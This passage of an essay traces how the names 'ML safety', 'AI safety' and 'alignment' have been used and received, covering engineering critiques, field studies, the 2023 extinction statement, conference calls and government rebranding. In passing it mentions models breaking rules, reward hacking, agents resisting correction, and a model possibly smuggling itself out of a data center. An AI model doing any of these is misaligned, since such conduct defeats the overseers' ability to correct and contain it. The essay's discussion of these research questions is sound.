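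Khlaaf argues that alignment belongs with the system requirements, because it concerns whether a system does what people intend. She thinks that developers who treat this as safety can avoid asking what harm would follow if the system did exactly what they wanted. She writes that alignment shouldn't even count as "a subset of safety", which is where Hendrycks and his colleagues had put it, though she doesn't cite their roadmap. They avoided the mistake that concerned her most, since they added three other areas because they didn't think alignment was enough. It is also hard to keep alignment entirely outside safety, because if human values include not hurting bystanders, an aligned car would try to avoid crashes. Khlaaf answers that good intentions never remove the need for a separate risk assessment, and the roadmap doesn't contradict that.

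Two of her other distinctions fit the program less well. She uses "security" for protecting a system from a hostile environment and "safety" for protecting the environment from the system. By those definitions, much of the research on adversarial attacks, which made up a large share of the 2022 workshop, would count at least partly as security. She also thinks nobody can assess a system's safety without specifying where and how people will use it. A skin-cancer classifier whose training data included few dark-skinned patients may be much more dangerous in one clinic than in another. ML researchers usually look for methods that work across many applications, so for Khlaaf, what they call a safety result is at most part of a safety assessment.

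Two years later Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism". They were particularly worried about military systems. Their main example was the safety case, which for engineers is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The acceptable level of risk has to come from outside the argument, and in a democracy, they said, the public and its representatives should help set it. They complained that Google DeepMind's framework for advanced models uses a safety case to set that level.

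Hendrycks and Mazeika's "nines" show how close the borrowing can be. Khlaaf and West explain the engineers' Safety Integrity Levels, which rise by factors of ten in the same way:

| Level | Works when needed | Nines of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 90 to 99% | 1 to 2 |
| SIL 2 | 99 to 99.9% | 2 to 3 |
| SIL 3 | 99.9 to 99.99% | 3 to 4 |
| SIL 4 | more than 99.99% | more than 4 |

Engineers use such a level to decide how much protection is enough for a hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika may well be right that no amount is ever enough for existential risks, but that gives engineers no target. On the other hand, Khlaaf and West's most serious worry is that someone will approve a dangerous system because its developer used a reassuring word. A research roadmap isn't a request for approval, so this worry applies much more to companies that sell AI than to the organizers of ML safety.

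The oil and gas engineer who reviewed the course criticized its use of the bow-tie diagram, in which engineers put an accident in the middle, measures that prevent it on the left and measures that limit the damage on the right. The course placed monitoring on the right. The reviewer thought it belonged on the left, because an alarm that detects a wet floor makes a fall less likely but doesn't help a person who has already fallen. Woodside replied that an anomaly detector could also stop people from using an AI system in dangerous situations. Detection belongs on the right if the event in the middle is the system meeting something unfamiliar, and on the left if it is the injury. The reviewer added that the right side would be empty for an existential catastrophe.

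AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, have mostly objected that the word "safety" leaves some people out. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites the roadmap as an example of frameworks that put technical problems first and neglect harms that people experience directly. It calls the whole area "AISE", for AI safety and ethics, to avoid choosing between the two camps' names. Others have asked who controls the vocabulary. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the money and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications. Hendrycks also believed that some subjects were unwelcome there, though he had extinction in mind rather than the industry's power.

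### Studies of the field

Social scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have since studied AI safety as a field. Of four such studies, only Harding and Kirk-Giannini's is known to discuss "ML safety" by name. The other three describe their subject as "AI safety", so they can show where the program fits but not how people reacted to its name.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself, examining web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members recruit newcomers and produce research through the same institutions, and each activity supports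 the other.

The ML safety program closely fits this description. It had a course, prizes and money from the FTX Future Fund, whose grants Ahmed and colleagues credit with strengthening the community. A sociologist could therefore treat "ML safety" as one of the community's recruiting efforts, regardless of its name. But Hendrycks was trying to bring in people who would never join that community, and a study of the community is not well suited to finding them.

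For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases in November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, then removed those that were off the subject, lacked a clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 of about 2,800. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes whether an agent would accept correction.

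Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose two heavily cited papers to represent each kind of risk. Both papers for noise and unusual data are by Hendrycks and co-authors, and both appeared before the roadmap. So a good part of what he later called ML safety was already typical of what other people would call AI safety. But the result depends partly on the search. A search that includes the word "robust" will find many papers on robustness, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged leaving out the forums and most of the preprints where people discuss existential risk.

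Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned in 2025 that if people equate AI safety with existential risk, researchers who have other reasons for caring about safety may feel excluded, and people who doubt the risk may resist safety measures. Hendrycks had reasoned in much the same way about his readers, but he and his colleagues responded by using a new name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead wanted to keep "AI safety" and persuade people that it covers everything from noisy data to extinction.

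Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. From 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 by searching for typical safety and ethics terms and then checking the matches with a language model. They labeled each author by the terms in that author's papers and drew a network connecting people who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7 percent, which suggests that a small number of people connect the two groups.

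The separation may be less complete than this sounds. Roytburg and Miller kept only authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of those had used terms from both lists. Their safety category includes robustness and distributional shift as well as existential risk, so it groups the researchers Hendrycks wanted to recruit with the people recruiting them. Someone could test whether "ML safety" brought those two together by using the same method inside the safety group and comparing how often robustness researchers wrote papers with alignment researchers before and after 2021. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the name from that of the prizes and the course.

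In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) come closest to discussing the name itself. They distinguish the definition people give when asked from the one their behavior implies. Many AI safety researchers would say that their field covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. In practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, these researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as outside the field and reserve "AI safety" for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause.

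One of their examples is the roadmap. They quote its definition of ML safety, which emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", as evidence that its authors were mainly concerned with catastrophe. They treat "AI safety", "AGI safety" and "ML safety" as three names for one discipline. So two readers from outside the program recognized its purpose from a single sentence in the main text, and the "ML" made no difference to them. But they were looking for such evidence, and they wrote after several years of public debate about extinction, so an ML researcher in 2021 could easily have read the same sentence without recognizing that purpose.

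They may also have read it a little too strongly. They say in a footnote that "long-tail risks" roughly means catastrophic risks, but in the roadmap the long tail also includes rare events on a much smaller scale, such as a misread stop sign. The ratings in the appendix support their interpretation better than the sentence they quoted does.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field should live up to the broad definition, because the boundaries of a discipline affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. They also criticize the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and list Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper among the works that connect the two. Defining AI safety that way would exclude philosophical arguments about superintelligence and many proposals for regulation, although both aim to prevent harm. Their preferred definition would include all of the roadmap's problems,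 as well as the work on privacy and fairness that the roadmap left out.

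## What happened to the name once extinction risk was discussed openly

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dawn Song, who had helped organize the 2022 workshop, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

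By 2023, Hendrycks's center was collecting signatures for a statement that used the word "extinction". Less than two years earlier, he and his co-authors had written "permanent catastrophe" to avoid putting off ML researchers. If the organizers had used "ML" mainly to distance themselves from the subject of extinction, use of the name should then have started to decline.

### What the statement changed

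In a short introduction to the statement, the center wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to counter pluralistic ignorance by creating "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. In the newsletter note he had worried about readers who would dismiss the risk. Here he was describing people who believed in it and kept quiet, though they were executives, whose reasons for silence are different from a professor's.

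The statement was one of several causes of the new openness. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and Hinton left Google at the start of May. ML researchers' median estimate of the risk hardly changed in these years, so the statement probably didn't persuade many of them. But it let a doctoral student mention extinction in the first paragraph of a paper and cite two of the best-known scientists in her field.

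Conference programs suggest how far the acceptable vocabulary has moved. In 2021 Hendrycks called research exclusively about AGI "a nonstarter" for most academics. In April 2026 ICLR hosted a workshop called "Post-AGI Science and Society", whose organizers thought AGI was becoming "increasingly plausible". Another workshop there was about recursive self-improvement, the process I. J. Good described. Its organizers wrote that the process was "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems".

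Neither workshop was about extinction, however. The "Post-AGI" organizers started from the fairly optimistic premise that AGI becomes "ubiquitous, reliable, and affordable", and wanted to discuss what happens then. These titles are good evidence that AGI is now a respectable subject, but weaker evidence that extinction has become one too.

### The organizers' later names

The Center for AI Safety started its *AI Safety Newsletter* in April 2023, the month before the statement, and published issue 86 on 24 November 2026. The ML Safety Newsletter has continued, but comes out much less often. Its latest issue seems to be issue 19, which Alignment Research Feed lists under March 2026. The Center for AI Safety also posted that issue under the title of its first item, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

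The two newsletters have different readers. The Center for AI Safety tells readers of the first that they need no technical background. In the notes to a February 2026 episode of that newsletter's podcast version, it directed anyone interested in "technical safety research" to the second. Alice Blair, who writes the ML Safety Newsletter, also co-wrote at least two issues of the first that summer. So one person at one organization uses both names, and the choice depends on how technical the material is, as the specialization reading predicts.

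Issue 19 isn't noticeably milder than the general newsletter either, and it discusses rogue AI despite the "ML" label. It covers an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to confess when it had broken the company's rules, and another in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professionals at finding vulnerabilities in a university's network. It also describes a way to compress a model so heavily that someone could smuggle it out of a data center through a slow connection. The center pointed out that the model might smuggle itself out.

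The center's teaching has moved further toward the term "AI". In 2024 Hendrycks published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced a free Coursera course called "Introduction to AI Safety". On its textbook page, the Center for AI Safety describes the course as an abridged and updated version with three modules, on what AI can do, the major risks and governance. The 2022 course, by contrast, required a solid background in deep learning.

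| Product | Intended for | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Undergraduates | Summer 2022 |
| Workshop on Machine Learning Safety | ML researchers | December 2022 |
| Introduction to ML Safety | Students who know deep learning | Classes in spring 2023, materials online in March 2025 |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Readers who want technical research | Issue 19, March 2026 |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Anyone | Issue 86, November 2026 |
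| Introduction to AI Safety | Anyone | Announced in October 2026 |

The newsletter is the only "ML safety" product that was clearly active in 2026. Most of the others had ended or gone quiet by mid-2023, which fits the stigma explanation. But their successors differ from them in subject and audience, and a course on governance for the general public would need a different name even if discussing extinction had never carried a stigma.

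The organizers also renamed one of the program's areas. In the roadmap, Hendrycks and colleagues called one of their four areas "Alignment" and described it as steering ML systems. The listing for *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* still used that word. By March 2025, the Center for AI Safety called the area "Control" on its *Introduction to ML Safety* page and explained it as reducing the hazards inherent in an ML system. Three of the area's four topics (value learning, machine ethics and intrasystem goals) had been under "Alignment" in the roadmap, but the fourth, honesty, had not.

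The center doesn't seem to have explained this. The most likely reason is that, as Hendrycks complained in his 2023 talk, people used "alignment" in too many senses.

In the introduction on the same page, before the syllabus, the center told students that the course would cover ways to reduce "existential risks (X-Risks) from strong AI", so if the name was once a euphemism, the center had stopped using it as one.

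### The conferences' words

NeurIPS listed "AI safety" as a topic in 2021. In its *Call For Papers 2025*, the term was just "safety", one of several examples of the social and economic aspects of machine learning. Its *Call For Papers 2026* contains neither "safety" nor "alignment", so a safety researcher would probably have to choose "Socio-technical aspects of AI" or a purely technical heading.

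In 2026, ICML listed safety under "trustworthy machine learning", next to reliability and robustness. ICLR's 2026 *Call for Papers* listed safety with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations", and ICLR kept that wording for 2027. ICLR's 2026 submission form also included "alignment" in the name of this area.

ICML's arrangement is closest to what the organizers of ML safety wanted, because it treats safety as a technical property of a model. None of the three conferences' lists uses the name "ML safety", but this is poor evidence that researchers rejected it, because the "ML" is redundant at a machine-learning conference.

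Workshop titles are a little more informative. Of the 102 workshops NeurIPS accepted for December 2026, two have "safety" in the title, one of them about the safety of children, and one has "alignment". *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists 44 workshops, and again two have "safety" in the title and one has "alignment". No title on either list contains "AI safety" or "ML safety". "Trustworthy" is more common than any of these terms, with three titles at NeurIPS and four at ICML.

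These numbers are too small to show a decline. In 2022, one of the 63 NeurIPS workshops named "machine learning safety" as its subject. At the same rate, the chance of finding none among the 102 workshops of 2026 would be about 20 percent, (62/63)¹⁰².

The nearest thing to a successor is a series called "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", which ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS all accepted in 2026. Song, who helped organize the ICLR edition, argued with her colleagues that AI agents need separate attention because they act autonomously and make decisions that nobody can reverse. The series is named after the technology it covers. Neu and Paquette reported that at least 60 of the 247 proposals they received had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, so the term was evidently popular with workshop organizers that year.

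Counts of papers would be a much better measure, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of "ML safety", "AI safety" and "alignment" over time. Anyone who makes one will have to check what the papers mean by "alignment", because a simple search would mix papers on human values with papers on "representational alignment", the study of how closely the internal workings of different neural systems, including brains, resemble each other. The organizers of an ICLR workshop on representational alignment counted 303 submissions on the subject in 2024, 443 in 2025 and 688 in 2026.

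### A political problem with "safety"

As extinction became easier to discuss, the American and British governments moved away from the word "safety". In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

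In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger, who used to work at the British institute, writes that he thinks the Trump administration and technology companies linked AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because the first efforts to make language models safe had focused on racial and gender bias. Krueger isn't sure how well the tactic worked, but he says it led to some rebranding as "AI security".

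He also quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Krueger published the post by 1 May 2026, and probably earlier that year, since he illustrates the older usage from his 2021 thesis. The quotation is a single anecdote, but it is good evidence that at least one researcher still thought some part of this subject disreputable three years after the statement, though the stigma was now attached to "safety" rather than "alignment".

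Meanwhile, "alignment" had become a common term in machine learning, gaining the acceptance that the organizers had wanted for "safety" but losing much of its earlier meaning. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that many AI researchers now use it to mean getting a language model to do what people want, not getting it to *want* to do so. He complains that when companies call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems aligned to them.

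The name "ML safety" would not have protected anyone from the new stigma, because politicians objected to the word "safety". People who wanted to avoid the stigma wrote "security" instead. The organizers mostly did not make this change, although an item in issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter refers to "AI security". The British institute has not entirely dropped "safety" either. NeurIPS (2025) advertised an "Agents Safety Panel" that the institute was running, under its new name, with the Center for AI Safety.

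Politicians have also adopted words that ML researchers once avoided. In September 2026 President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. They describe the companies' promises as commitments to "AI safety practices", but the accord's title doesn't include the word "safety".

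### Other reasons for the return to "AI"

The organizers would have had good reasons to write "AI" more often after 2022 even if the stigma had not changed. ChatGPT introduced millions of people to a language model, and they called it AI. Anyone who wanted to reach voters or legislators had to use the same word, and the center increasingly wanted to reach them, as its general newsletter and textbook show.

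ML researchers were changing their vocabulary too. The term "AI" appeared in two of the 12 topics in the NeurIPS call for 2025 and in nine of the 21 in the 2026 call, including "Data-centric aspects of AI" and "AI/ML for sustainability". So by 2026 the organizers had less reason to write "ML" for these readers, who were themselves more comfortable with "AI".

The subject had also grown too broad for "ML" to describe it well. In the fall of 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught *CS 2881 AI Safety* at Harvard. Some of the lectures would have suited a course on ML safety, such as those on how companies train language models and how models get rewards without doing the intended task. Others covered economic effects, regulation and biosecurity, and the schedule included a question session with Sam Altman of OpenAI.

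These causes all began at about the same time as the fall in stigma, so we can't separate their effects by date. Looking only at what the organizers wrote for other researchers after 2023 helps, because it keeps the audience the same. Ren and colleagues put "AI Safety Benchmarks" in the subtitle of *Safetywashing* in 2024, though they wrote "ML safety research" in the text. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* page describes its work as support for the "AI safety research ecosystem". The ML Safety Newsletter is the exception, since it has "ML Safety" in its name.

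The organizers now use "AI safety" with researchers, as the stigma explanation predicts. But the change is smaller than it looks, because Hendrycks and Mazeika had already used that name in a 2022 academic paper, before the statement and ChatGPT.
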